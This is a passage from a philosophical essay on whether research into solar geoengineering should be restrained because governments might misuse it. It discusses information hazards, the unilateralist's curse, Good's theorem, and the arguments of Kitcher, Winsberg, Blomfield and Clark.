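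Publishing these scenarios would probably help potential victims more than aggressors. A major power can run the models itself, and its military may already have done so. Many poorer countries can't, and without published work they would have trouble recognising a hostile programme or judging how a neighbour's might affect their rainfall. A weaker aggressor would learn more from publication but would struggle to keep spraying for years. It might manage a brief release to disrupt or intimidate, which worries the scholars themselves.

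A study that identified the most damaging arrangement would be a data hazard as well as an attention hazard. Researchers could reduce the danger by publishing the general finding and leaving out the exact settings that would do the most harm. For example, they could report that spraying in only one hemisphere can shift tropical rains, which is already well known.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups may also make the same dangerous discovery, and any one of them can publish it. Suppose ten groups have made a discovery whose publication would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 40%. With twenty groups, it rises to about 64%.

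The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in the example is reckless or malicious, and each group is right 95% of the time, but the most optimistic group decides for everybody. The same calculation applies to laboratories deciding whether to build a mirror bacterium and to countries deciding whether to start spraying.

The 40% figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. But they read the same journals and may overlook the same things. If they always erred together, the risk would stay at 5% no matter how many groups there were, but no group could count on the others to notice its mistake.

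Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The groups can share their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. A group that can't consult the others can take their restraint as a sign that it may be too optimistic. The groups can also agree to follow a joint decision, such as a majority vote. Even a rule that only two of the ten groups must judge publication safe would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 40% to about 9%.

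A rule that let any group veto publication would instead be too restrictive. If publishing would do good, and each of the ten groups had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them blocked it. Regulators who must all approve an experiment face the same problem.

The warning about mirror life followed something like the first remedy. Thirty-eight people from many fields, including some who had wanted to create the organism, published it only after a long joint analysis. That is better than one alarmed scientist writing an article, although people who agree to sign a warning are not a random sample of experts.

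Deferring to others is riskier when the reason for their silence is unclear. They may have kept quiet because they judged the subject dangerous, or because they found it dull or feared for their reputations. Bostrom notes that serious academics may avoid topics that attract cranks, leaving important work undone. Crutzen thought geoengineering research had become something of a taboo. If he had assumed that his colleagues said little because they had weighed the risks, he might have deferred to a judgement that few of them had made.

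Consultation also exposes the secret to more people. In the dispute over publishing bird flu experiments, scientists pointed out that well over 100 organisations, with perhaps 1,000 experts, would need the details, far too many for the information to stay confidential.

### What silence costs

Caution can also reinforce itself and keep people out of discussions they ought to have, according to *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement. The post proposes a manual with clearer guidance on what is hazardous, and points to the British defence ministry's practice of giving classified information only to those who need it for their work. In a forum discussion of *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, a commenter welcomed the report's release because secrecy had left outsiders unable to tell how serious biological risks were.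 With one worst case public, people could at least use a real example when arguing about funding rules and laboratory controls.

Secrecy is a particular problem for anyone who wants a legal ban, because legislators have to give reasons for a law, and voters and opposing experts have to be able to check them. If the scientists who warned about mirror life had told only a few officials, a government might have quietly stopped some grants, but it would have been hard to win agreement in other countries or to find out whether the analysis was wrong. They instead invited other scientists to send them counter-evidence.

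As a compromise, biosecurity specialists have proposed sharing dangerous information first, or only, with those who can use it for defence. They also recommend considering the hazard before an experiment begins, when there is no result yet to withhold. Selective sharing works well in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw can tell the software company privately and give it time to fix the program.

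Biologists can sometimes tell vaccine makers about a weakness before anyone else. In geoengineering, the defenders are much harder to separate from the people who might misuse the knowledge. Governments need to know what aerosol injection would do to prepare for it, object to it or agree on rules, and voters need to know to hold their governments to account. Opponents of the research expect these same governments and voters to respond wrongly.

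## When new knowledge makes outcomes worse

Research could leave the world worse off than ignorance would if governments and voters respond wrongly to what scientists find. The second premise of the predicted-misuse argument is that, on average, it will. Many people find this hard to believe because knowing more seems as if it can only help. Decision theorists have proved something close to that intuition, but the proof depends on conditions that research on public problems often fails to meet.

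### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a note proving that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who will use it as she judges best. (An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.) Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

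An invented example shows how the proof works. Suppose a government is deciding whether to deploy aerosol injection. Deployment has a 0.2 probability of being beneficial, with a value of 10, and a 0.8 probability of being harmful, with a value of −20. Not deploying has a value of 0. A free and perfect test would show in advance whether deployment would be beneficial or harmful. The table multiplies the value of each choice by the probability of each test result.

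| | Test shows benefit | Test shows harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × −20 = −16 | −14 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, the government has to choose a row. The second row, not deploying, is better and has an expected value of 0. With the test, the government can choose the better entry in each column, which gives 2 + 0 = 2, so the test is worth 2.

The proof generalises this. Let v(j,k) be the entry for option j and result k. Then

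Σₖ maxⱼ v(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ v(j,k).

The left side is the expected value of picking the best option after seeing each result, and the right side is the expected value of picking one option beforehand. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has seen the result can still pick the option she would have picked without it. The two sides are equal if the same option is best whatever the result. The proof also holds for imperfect tests.

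Philosophers have found exceptions to the theorem. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that it may be false and that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities. That could matter here, because nobody can justify a single probability that spraying would do more good than harm. But the case against geoengineering research relies mostly on two simpler problems.

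In his defence of the research, Winsberg describes two ways it could make outcomes worse, which he calls "unGoodian costs of learning". The research may have side effects, such as signalling to governments that they can relax, and the people who act on the results may read them differently from the person deciding whether the research should happen. The price of the research hardly matters by comparison, since it is tiny next to what is at stake in deploying or not deploying.

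### When someone else makes the decision

Good's theorem assumes that whoever evaluates the test trusts the judgement of whoever will use it. This assumption can fail even when they are the same person, if she expects to misread the evidence later, and it fails more often when they are different people. For example, some anti-discrimination rules hide an applicant's sex from assessors. One reason is that the assessors might give the information more weight than it deserves. *The Principle of Total Evidence* (Schurz 2024) discusses the apparent conflict between such rules and the principle that we should use all our evidence.

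In the example, suppose a funder is deciding whether to pay for the test, and a government will decide whether to deploy. The government always deploys after a good result. After a bad result it should hold back, but with probability f it deploys anyway, perhaps because most of the harm will fall abroad. The test is then worth

2 − (0.8 × 20 × f) = 2 − 16f.

This is negative once f exceeds 1/8, so a free and perfect test would be harmful on average if the government ignored one bad result in seven.

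The threshold is low because the harm is both larger and more likely than the benefit. It would be lower still if deployment were less promising. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of benefit, the perfect test would be worth only 0.01, and the government would cancel that out by ignoring about one bad result in 2,000. Winsberg recognises that someone who is nearly certain aerosol injection can't help will expect research to change people's minds mainly by misleading them.

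He replies that such near-certainty is unreasonable. Warming is likely to do more damage than the foreseeable side effects of spraying, and there is at least some chance that spraying would bring a net benefit. He admits that this last claim is partly moral. Suppose a scheme gave 10 units of benefit to each of 90% of the world's people and did 40 units of harm to each of the others. The average gain would be 5 units, which would satisfy a simple utilitarian. Someone else might approve only if the winners compensated the losers, or might not approve at all, and climate models can't resolve that disagreement.

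Suppose now that the government, rather than never deploying without the test, would do so with probability 0.2, perhaps in a panic after a run of deadly heatwaves. Deploying without the test is worth −14, so the expected value without research is 0.2 × −14 = −2.8. Research is better if 2 − 16f is greater than −2.8, or f is below 0.3. Even a government that ignored one bad result in four would do better with the research than without it.

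More generally, if the government would deploy without the test with probability g, research is better when

f < 0.125 + 0.875g.

The right side is never smaller than g, so in this example research can do harm only if it makes deployment in the bad case more likely than it would have been without the research. Even then, the research may be worth doing, because it also ensures deployment in the good case. When g is 0.2 and f is 0.3, the test raises the overall chance of deployment from 20% to 44%, and the expected value is no lower than without the test. So even good evidence that research leads to deployment would not by itself establish the second premise.

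### What the economic models find

*Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?* (Quaas, Quaas and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a more realistic model. The first of three generations decides whether to study solar geoengineering, the second decides how far to cut emissions, and the third decides whether to deploy. Research makes deployment more likely, and in some conditions it reduces the emissions cuts that the first generation can expect from the second, but neither effect is enough to make research a mistake.

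In their model, refusing even free research can be rational only if two conditions both hold. The first is that people discount hyperbolically, giving the near future extra weight compared with later periods, so the second generation cuts emissions less than the first would like. The other condition is that the second generation would not increase its cuts strongly enough if research showed that geoengineering was harmful. Both are empirical claims about how people would behave. The model also assumes that the generation deciding on deployment would use the technology exactly when the first generation would want it to, which opponents doubt.

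In *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz (2013) drop that assumption and suppose that a later generation cares less about the side effects of spraying than the present one does. If this bias is strong enough, or developing the technology costs enough, the present generation is better off not developing it. But if development is cheap, the present generation may do best to develop the technology and cut emissions more than it otherwise would, since a cooler planet gives its successors less reason to spray. This is a good answer in theory to the fear of misuse, but it requires extra cuts from governments that have not made the ones they already promised.

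Holding back research also means losing its benefits. Harding, Belaia and Keith (2023), in *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, estimate that reducing the uncertainty about how well geoengineering works by a third by 2030 would be worth around $4.5 trillion, mostly through lower climate damage. This figure measures what the information is worth to people who use it sensibly, so it corresponds to the 2 in the example rather than to 2 − 16f. But Harding and colleagues also find that biased judgement matters. Over-confidence in geoengineering is a serious and costly error in their analysis, leading to too much spraying and too few emissions cuts, and ruling it out too early through under-confidence can be roughly as costly.

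In the invented example, the government would lose 2 if it always failed to deploy after a good result and 16 if it always deployed after a bad one. Whether the real losses would be this unequal depends on how much good or harm spraying would do, which is largely what the research is meant to determine.

### Side effects of doing the research

Research could also do harm before it produces any results. Suppose news of the programme leads governments to relax their emissions cuts, which does 1 unit of harm. If the government would never deploy without the test, the research is then worth 1 − 16f, which is negative once f exceeds 1/16. If the side effect did more than 2 units of harm, the research would do net harm even if the government always responded correctly to the results. Good's theorem can't rule this out, because it concerns only the use of information.

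The surveys Winsberg cites agree with the Yale experiment. Most people say that learning about geoengineering would not weaken their own support for emissions cuts, though many of them expect it to weaken other people's. He concludes that the effect is uncertain and perhaps slightly positive, which seems fair for the general public, though not for ministers.

Winsberg also thinks the answer is largely irrelevant, because emissions cuts are already too slow to prevent dangerous warming. But slow cuts don't make the answer irrelevant. Three degrees of warming would be much worse than two, so anything that weakened the cuts further would still do damage after the world had missed its targets.

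### Kitcher on research into group differences

Winsberg takes his framework from Kitcher's argument against a very different kind of research. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher mentions the long series of studies claiming that women, or members of some racial groups, are naturally less able to fill certain social roles. In a later chapter, he argues that scientists ought not to do such research under certain conditions. These conditions concern a society where the group is already worse off, partly because people used to believe it was naturally inferior, and where traces of that belief survive.

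One condition is that people in this society give the claim of inferiority more credence than the evidence supports. The evidence is also likely to be indecisive. A careful reader would then give the claim a probability of about 0.5, but most people are so biased that they treat it as almost proved.

Another condition is that people move back towards the old belief if the evidence seems to favour the claim, but hardly anything changes if it seems to count against the claim, because people who act on the prejudice usually deny holding it. The last condition is that a revival of the belief harms the group, for instance because governments withdraw programmes that help its members.

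When all this is true, the research has a good chance of making the group's lives worse and almost no chance of making them better. Its expected utility for the group is therefore negative. Kitcher counts only the effects on those who are already worse off. He argues that the duty to protect them is much less controversial than any duty to seek the truth, especially when the research is unlikely to find it.

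In the aerosol example, a good result benefits the world by 2 on average, and research does harm only if f is large enough to outweigh that benefit. Kitcher's case has no such benefit, so the equivalent formula would be −16f, and any misreading would make the research harmful.

Kitcher thinks the historical evidence for biased reading is good. He sees the same pattern from the skull measurers of the 19th century to recent claims about the inheritance of intelligence, in which people accept a theory of natural inequality, critics eventually show that the evidence doesn't support it, and after a pause another version appears. He is more cautious about the asymmetric response. He observes that books defending natural inequality usually outsell the replies, and that the replies produce no wave of public investment in equality, but he calls this only a prima facie case that would take a lot of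 detailed sociological work to confirm.

Kitcher considers the objection that the same reasoning would have silenced Galileo and Darwin. He answers that they contradicted what nearly everyone around them believed, so people were biased against their conclusions. Researchers who claim to have found racial differences often confirm what many people privately think, even though they contradict what people say in public.

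*Two Millian Arguments* replies to Kitcher with an idea from the philosopher Helen Longino, who argues that open criticism helps a scientific community overcome its biases by exposing the assumptions behind them. The history Kitcher recounts gives this some support, since critics did expose the errors. But they often took a long time, and the public had accepted the theories in the meantime.

Kitcher opposes a government ban on the research. He argues that people would conclude the government was hiding an unpleasant truth, and the prejudice would grow stronger. He doubts that withdrawing public money would work any better. He also expects the scientists most attracted to the subject to be the least likely to accept his argument. He concludes that researchers ought to refrain, even though nobody can safely force them to.

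### Whether aerosol research is a similar case

Winsberg finds no true parallel in research on aerosol injection. He sees no deep prejudice that would lead people to overrate the evidence for spraying, and no reason to think they would ignore evidence against it. He is probably right on the second point, as the history of iron fertilisation suggests. Favourable findings could also help badly off people, since many of those most exposed to extreme heat are poor.

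The argument about bias is less convincing. If Gardiner is right about moral corruption, people who don't want to cut emissions have a motive to believe in geoengineering as a cheap alternative. But there is also a bias against geoengineering, because many people find it repellent, and several American states have banned it. Kitcher can cite more than a century of errors that were mostly in the same direction. Nobody has a comparable record for geoengineering, so it is hard to say which bias would prevail among the people who decide.

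Research on aerosol injection does meet one of Kitcher's conditions, because it is likely to be indecisive. Winsberg himself expects substantial uncertainty about aerosol injection's overall effects to remain. The example was therefore too favorable to research in assuming a perfect test. Suppose instead that nine times in ten the result is unclear and the chance of benefit stays at 0.2, and that the government always responds correctly to a clear result. The test is then worth only 0.2. Each deployment after an unclear result loses 14 on average, so the research would do more harm than good if the government deployed after just 2% of the unclear results.

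But this again assumes that the government would never deploy without research. If there is a 20% chance that it would deploy anyway, the research is worth having unless the government deploys after more than about 24% of the unclear results. Opponents who expect politicians to misread unclear results should therefore say what they expect them to do without any results.

Misreading can begin with the researchers, a danger Winsberg takes seriously because of studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Among studies of low doses, 90% of those funded by government found significant toxic effects, while none of those funded by industry did. This difference could arise without fraud, because the chemical mimics oestrogen and the industry studies tended to use strains of rat that are less sensitive to it. Toxicologists have since adopted standards for which animals such studies may use.

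Winsberg draws a premise from this that he calls Bias Reduction. It is that public support for aerosol research will bring the research into the open and encourage shared standards, and that the resulting fall in bias will outweigh any extra respectability that biased projects gain. He points to an international project in which climate modellers run the same geoengineering simulations and compare the results. He rates the evidence for this premise as very strong in his conclusion, although earlier in the paper he says only that he suspects it is true and has no proof.

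The earlier description is more accurate. The bisphenol A studies show that funding can affect results and make it plausible that common standards would help. They don't show how much respectability a public programme would give to biased private work. Bias Reduction also concerns only the quality of the findings, so it wouldn't affect a government that understands a bad result and deploys anyway.

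### Rogue states and shared norms

Winsberg's next premise, Rogue Nation, is that even without research, there is a significant probability that some state will eventually try aerosol injection alone as the climate gets worse, because it is so cheap and powerful, and that this state is likely to do it badly. He considers the premise almost certainly true. In the example, it means that g is well above zero.

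The low price of aerosol injection gives the premise some support, but relatively few countries could deploy it on their own in the near future. "Almost certainly" is therefore too strong for the next decade or two, though the premise is more plausible over a longer period.

Winsberg adds that the findings are unlikely to change the overall risk of a state acting alone. If research revealed serious side effects in some regions, it would mostly change which states were tempted to do so. If he is right, the probability of deployment in the bad case is the same with or without research, so f equals g and research is better by 2 − 2g, which is never negative. This is a strong argument for research, but it assumes that the results would not make a rogue deployment easier. That assumption is more plausible for climate modelling than for engineering work on how to release the particles.

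His remaining main premise is that research would make a rogue deployment less likely. According to Research Builds Norms, public research creates a community of scientists who agree on which experiments are acceptable, and their standards can become a basis for international rules. Officials may defer to such a community partly to protect themselves from blame, even when the scientists have not removed the uncertainty. His main example is from the Cold War, when joint research on earthquakes by American and Soviet scientists helped their governments negotiate treaties limiting nuclear tests.

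Winsberg says the evidence makes this premise more likely than not. The earthquake research is an especially favourable example, because seismology also gave each side a way to detect the other's underground tests. A shared climate model would not help either side detect the other's spraying. In recent negotiation studies funded by ARIA, participants often overlooked scientific experts, which is some evidence against him. His premise seems possible but unproved, and it is the one that Megan Blomfield's work most directly challenges.

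### Blomfield on agreeing before anyone knows who would gain

Blomfield (2015), in *Geoengineering in a climate of uncertainty*, argues that even laboratory research could make fair international rules harder to achieve. She starts from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. Since anyone might turn out to be among the worst off, everyone would have a selfish reason to choose principles that protect the worst off.

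Blomfield argues that governments are in a slightly similar position, because nobody can yet reliably predict which regions would gain from spraying and which would lose. Any country might suffer a ruinous drought, so every country has a reason to want rules that protect the losers. Research on regional effects would remove that reason for countries that learned they would probably gain. The research could do this damage even if its predictions were unreliable, because countries only have to believe that they would gain.

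Suppose the −20 in the example is a worldwide total, made up of a gain of 5 for one powerful country and a loss of 25 for all the others. Before the test, no country knows which one would gain, so all of them might sign a treaty forbidding deployment without general consent. After the test, the country that would gain has a reason to refuse and perhaps to start spraying. The research has therefore raised f, even though no one has misread the evidence.

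Blomfield therefore proposes a temporary moratorium on studies, including computer modelling, of how the effects of geoengineering would vary by region, until fair and effective institutions exist. She takes no position on whether geoengineering could ever be justified. As evidence that her worry is realistic, she cites a writer who defended geoengineering research because the United States could learn from it which policies served its national interest, and who opposed any international law that might restrict the country's freedom to act.

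Her central premise is the empirical claim that uncertainty about who would gain makes fair agreement more likely. The direct evidence is a few economic models of environmental treaties. In some of these, countries cooperate less once they know who will win and lose. Blomfield calls these conclusions tentative.

Winsberg agrees that her argument would be a compelling reason to delay if its premise were true. But he thinks some countries can already guess whether they would gain or lose, and that rich Gulf oil states and the United States would probably gain if sea levels rose dangerously. He notes that the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the Swiss-led proposal that failed at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019. Keith (2019) says the proposal was withdrawn amid disagreements over language, and argues that avoiding research and debate now may increase the risk of misuse later. Winsberg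 also fears that a taboo without shared knowledge would create suspicion and lead to secret research.

More than a decade after Blomfield's proposal, regional rainfall is still highly uncertain and governments have no binding agreement. This suggests that ignorance is not enough to make governments negotiate, although her moratorium has not been fairly tested, because the modelling never stopped. She also thought a delay would do little harm, since nobody expected to need geoengineering soon. That assumption is less safe now that warming could pass 2°C by the middle of the century.

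Research might even bring countries' interests closer together. Winsberg describes a 2019 modelling study in which reducing sunlight enough to offset half the warming from doubled carbon dioxide produced substantially fewer losers than many people had expected. The study modelled a uniformly dimmer sun rather than sprayed particles, so the effects of real spraying could be less even. But if later work confirmed the result, countries would have less reason to fight over spraying.

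The moratorium would also be hard to apply evenly. If major powers kept modelling regional effects in secret, other countries would negotiate with governments that already knew who would gain, which is what Blomfield wants to avoid.

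## Whether to plan around other people's expected wrongdoing

The calculations about aerosol research treated a government's future mistakes as a fact to plan around, like the weather. The third premise of the predicted-misuse argument depends on this being legitimate, because other people's expected wrongdoing can be a reason for us to hold back only if we are entitled to count on it. But a government, unlike the weather, can choose to behave well, and it may seem wrong to let bad choices that nobody has made yet determine what everyone else should do.

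### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1970s, mostly using an example that Holly Smith introduced in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never reviews the paper, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to do the review, but if she agrees to do it, she won't.

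Actualists hold that what an agent ought to do now depends on what she would do later, so Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists hold that it depends on the best course she could follow, even if she would not follow it. The best course is to agree and then review the paper, so on their view she ought to agree.

The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. A reliable professor would have to help the student, but Procrastinate has no such obligation because she is unreliable. Another objection is that actualism implies a murderer ought to kill one person today if he would otherwise choose to kill ten tomorrow, even though he could easily kill nobody.

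Possibilism has the opposite problem, because following it can produce the worst outcome. In *Actualism and possibilism*, Timmerman and Cohen imagine that Brandi's friend has invited her to a concert. Brandi could go and be supportive, but if she went, the music would irritate her so much that she would murder her friend. Possibilism still implies that she should go. Possibilists answer that Brandi has an unconditional duty to go and behave well, and a conditional duty to stay home if she won't do that.

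Other philosophers have sought a middle position. Securitists hold that what an agent ought to do depends on what she can make sure of now. If Procrastinate could guarantee the review by making a firm resolution today, she ought to accept, even if she is not going to make that resolution. If no resolution would last, she ought to decline. Timmerman and Cohen think securitism has the same problems as actualism, and they propose hybridism, which distinguishes two senses of "ought". On this view, Procrastinate *morally* ought to accept but *practically* ought to decline, because declining limits the damage from her own failings.

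### When the later choice is someone else's

Possibilism does not support the view that scientists should do their work and leave politicians to behave properly, though it may seem to. Woodard explains in *What's wrong with possibilism* that possibilists idealise only the agent's own later choices. When the later choice belongs to somebody else, they consider what that person would do, as actualists do.

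Suppose Smith is deciding whether to help organise a charity event. If the danger is that Smith himself won't turn up on the day, possibilists say he should agree to help, because he could turn up. If the danger is that Jones won't turn up, they say Smith should take that into account, even though Jones could turn up just as easily. Similarly, they say that if Procrastinate asks a friend whether to agree to review a paper, the friend should tell her to decline, because nothing the friend says will get the paper reviewed.

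A climate scientist deciding whether to study aerosol injection is in the same position as the friend, or as Smith when he depends on Jones, because politicians rather than she herself might misuse her results. Actualists and possibilists therefore agree that she should consider what those politicians would probably do.

Woodard regards this asymmetry as a weakness in possibilism. He finds it odd to care about an act's effects in general but ignore them completely when they come through the agent's own later behaviour. He suggests that people with possibilist sympathies should talk about reasons instead of obligations. One reason to do an act might be that it belongs to the best possible pattern of action, and another would be its likely effects. He leaves open whether such a pattern could include the actions of other agents. If it could, the scientist would have some reason to do her part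 in a pattern where governments use research well, even if her own government won't. She would still have to weigh that reason against the harm she expected.

Rule consequentialism, the view that we should follow the rules that would have the best results if people generally followed them, comes closer to implying that she should ignore the politicians. But Woodard points out that all its leading forms allow exceptions when the stakes are very high, and a badly managed climate could easily qualify. Only the strictest moral theories would make predicted misuse irrelevant. Planning around other people's wrongdoing is therefore legitimate in the ordinary case, where one person does the research and another misuses it. Supporters of research may likewise plan around governments' failure to cut emissions.

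### Whether a state, a generation or humanity is one agent

The dispute between actualists and possibilists matters if the agent that does the research is also the agent that will misuse it. Someone who says "we shouldn't study geoengineering, because we would misuse it" makes us sound like Professor Procrastinate, but whether we resemble her depends on whether both uses of "we" refer to the same agent.

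A state can plausibly count as a single agent, because it has procedures for making decisions and can make promises that later governments are expected to keep. Britain now pays for much of the research and might one day misuse the results. A possibilist would tell Britain to follow the best course open to it, which might well be to do the research and use it wisely. An actualist would first ask what Britain was likely to do with the findings.

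But the ministers who approve the funding today will probably have left office before anyone could deploy the technology. They can pass a law or sign a treaty, but a later parliament can repeal the law or leave the treaty. Securitists say we should treat the parts of our own future that we can't secure the way we treat another agent's future. *Deliberative Openness and the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2015), a blog post defending actualism, similarly says that if nothing a person resolves now can affect what they do later, their future self is in that respect like a different person.

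On this approach, how much control Britain's present government has over its successors matters more than whether Britain is one agent. If ministers could make misuse very unlikely by signing a treaty now, they should sign it, and they can't give the misuse as their reason for stopping the research. If they could do nothing to restrain their successors, they should plan around those successors as they would around a foreign government.

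A generation is a much weaker candidate, because it has no procedure for deciding anything. It includes both the owner of a coal mine and the people campaigning to close it. Humanity is weaker still, and its governments have twice failed to agree even to request an assessment of the science. If everyone cooperated, "we" could cut emissions fast enough to limit the need for geoengineering, but no scientist or funder can make that choice for everyone.

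### Horton and Keith on self-interested states

Both sides of the geoengineering debate already make predictions about other people's conduct. In *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering*, Clark asks each side to make these predictions accurate and to use the same ones throughout its argument.

Her demand for accuracy counts against arguments that assume full compliance, in which everyone cuts emissions from now on as fast as morality requires. David Keith, who then led Harvard's solar geoengineering research group, argued in 2021 that research would be worthwhile even in a world that eliminated emissions by 2050. Warming of 1.5 or 2°C would still bring severe heatwaves and storms, and the poor would suffer most. Other writers think aerosol injection could allow a slower, less disruptive change to clean energy, with more time to retrain fossil fuel workers who lose their jobs.

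Clark finds arguments that assume full compliance useful for setting a goal and for identifying who is to blame when the world falls short of it. They can't settle what to do now, because not everyone will comply. For example, limiting warming to 1.5°C would have required global coal use to fall by around 80% this decade. Research that would be right if everyone behaved well might be wrong if many people won't, because they may also misuse the results.

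The more common case for geoengineering research assumes that some countries will not meet their obligations. In 2016 Keith and Joshua Horton argued that emissions cuts will probably remain too small, that this will be disastrous for the global poor, and that a well-researched programme of aerosol injection could relieve much of the harm in the short term. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin objected in 2018 that rich countries which cared about the poor could pay for adaptation abroad or take on a larger share of emissions cuts. Horton and Keith seem to assume that they will do neither, so she asked why anyone should expect the same countries to put the poor first when they develop geoengineering.

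Clark reads this as a charge of inconsistency and thinks Horton and Keith can answer it. They said that countries using aerosol injection for their own benefit might help the poor as "a virtual byproduct", not that rich countries would put the poor first. A rich country that pays for sea walls in Bangladesh gets little in return, but one that cools the planet to protect its own cities also cools Bangladesh. Horton and Keith can therefore assume in both cases that rich countries help poor ones only when doing so also benefits the rich countries.

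Clark recognises that their reply depends on an empirical claim. She cites research suggesting that aerosol injection could increase the risk of malaria in some developing countries, though she suspects that unchecked warming would be so bad that the poor would still gain overall. Benefits to other countries as a byproduct are more plausible for temperature than for rainfall, because a self-interested country could choose a pattern of spraying that suited its own farmers but caused drought for farmers elsewhere.

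Horton and Keith's assumption also creates a problem that Hourdequin did not raise. If rich countries cut emissions only when it suits them, a cheap way to relieve the damage should make them cut even less. Lamar Smith, who chaired the science committee of the US House of Representatives, said some scientists believed geoengineering could bring environmental benefits "at a cheaper cost than regulations". Supporters of research who expect governments to fail at cutting emissions, but also to keep cutting them once aerosol injection is available, need to explain why governments would continue.

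### Critics who trust governments to decarbonise

Clark finds the same fault among opponents of research. Her example is a 2022 letter in which more than 60 scientists and other academics called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. They wrote that the current world order "seems unfit" to reach agreements on fair and effective control of the technology, but that decarbonising the economy "is feasible if the right steps are taken". Clark asks why a world order that can't govern aerosol injection should be able to replace its entire energy system within a few decades.

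The critics might say that research itself changes how governments will behave, because rich countries might still agree to rapid emissions cuts before the research but won't afterwards. Clark accepts that this would be consistent, but she says anyone who attaches a "special pessimism" to the technology has to justify it. One justification is that voters will care less about emissions when they see less climate damage. But the prospect of such a drastic remedy may make people more willing to cut emissions, and if spraying reduced the cost of adapting to climate change, governments would have more money for clean energy. She thinks nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger.

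Another justification, which Clark does not consider, is that the same self-interested governments could be better at replacing coal than at governing aerosol injection. A country can build solar farms because they are cheap, without anyone else's agreement. Governing aerosol injection fairly would require powerful countries to accept decisions they disliked. The critics can therefore be somewhat more hopeful about clean energy than about geoengineering without contradicting themselves. Heavy recent investment in clean energy supports them a little, but it hasn't yet brought global emissions down.

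### Assuming that the powerful will not comply

Clark uses an invented example to show that the right response to expected wrongdoing depends on how people will misbehave. Ten people are building a dam to hold back a flood, and five of them refuse to do their share. If those five just sit and drink coffee, the others should work harder and finish the dam. If instead they steal materials at night and break down whatever has been built, the others may do better to give up on the dam and prepare for the flood separately.

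A government that ignores a finding about monsoons does no more harm than the idle builders, and other governments can still use the finding. A government that cites it as a reason to keep its coal plants open is more like the builders who break down the dam. To justify restricting research, opponents have to predict something like this second kind of behaviour.

Clark proposes "Noncompliance of the Powerful", the assumption that powerful political actors will go on advancing what they take, perhaps mistakenly, to be their own interests. Both those interests and the list of powerful actors can change. She offers this in place of the common assumption that states act only in the interests of their current citizens, which she thinks is inaccurate because leaders may be corrupt and a state may not have a single interest. To support focusing on powerful actors rather than whole nations, she cites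 research by the political scientist Martin Gilens and others, who found that when ordinary Americans want a policy that the economic elite oppose, it usually fails.

Under this assumption, she describes two futures. In one, scientists give up research on aerosol injection. Fossil-fuel interests still slow the change to clean energy, warming goes well beyond 1.5°C, and nobody has a way to relieve the damage quickly. In the other, well-funded research continues. Powerful actors use it to delay emissions cuts further, and if they deploy the technology, they choose the temperature that suits the richest economies. The risks of termination shock and conflict between states also rise.

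Clark does not say which future is better. In her view, evidence that research slows emissions cuts would not settle whether to do the research, because the first future is bad too. We should assume that research will slow the cuts and then ask whether it is still worth doing.

This improves on arguments that compare the worst result of research with the best result of doing without it. But Clark's assumption is only a sketch, and it predicts very little until someone specifies who the powerful are and what they think is good for them. An oil company may see aerosol injection as a way to keep selling oil, while an insurance company with heavy storm losses may want both the aerosols and the emissions cuts. Clark also leaves rules for governing geoengineering out of both futures, and admits that such rules could change what powerful actors find worth doing.

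### When smaller emissions cuts would be wrong

So far, both sides have assumed that cutting emissions less because of geoengineering would be wrong. The philosopher David Morrow (2014), in *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, asked why it would be. If geoengineering were expected to be effective enough, it might justify somewhat smaller emissions cuts, just as a town with a new flood barrier can reasonably spend less on sandbags.

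Morrow compares the effects of research with a "baseline portfolio", the mix of climate policies that governments would choose if no further research took place. Research does harm by weakening emissions cuts only if the resulting mix is worse than the baseline, which could happen if governments scaled back the cuts heavily or planned the change badly. Morrow uses three ethical perspectives to describe which mixes would count as worse. He finds several ways research might push governments towards them, but thinks it is hard to know in advance whether it would, so he recommends that researchers take precautions.

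Clark notes that people who fear geoengineering will weaken emissions cuts often mean different things by this. Some think it is wrong to depart at all from the cuts we would need without geoengineering. Others think the technology would change how fast we ought to cut, and Keith observes that a simple utilitarian calculation would favour slower cuts if spraying reduced the total damage. Clark adds that relying on a technology that is ready to use is morally very different from relying on one that may never work.

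Suppose a government delays closing a coal mine for two years to retrain the miners, after aerosol injection has been tested and other countries have agreed to it. That might be a reasonable use of the technology. If the government instead cancelled the closure this year because scientists had won a grant to study aerosols, it would be gambling with other people's safety. A survey showing that research had reduced support for emissions cuts would not distinguish between these cases. The first premise of the predicted-misuse argument is that others will respond *wrongly*, so its defenders have to show something more like the second case.

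### How the baseline decides the comparison

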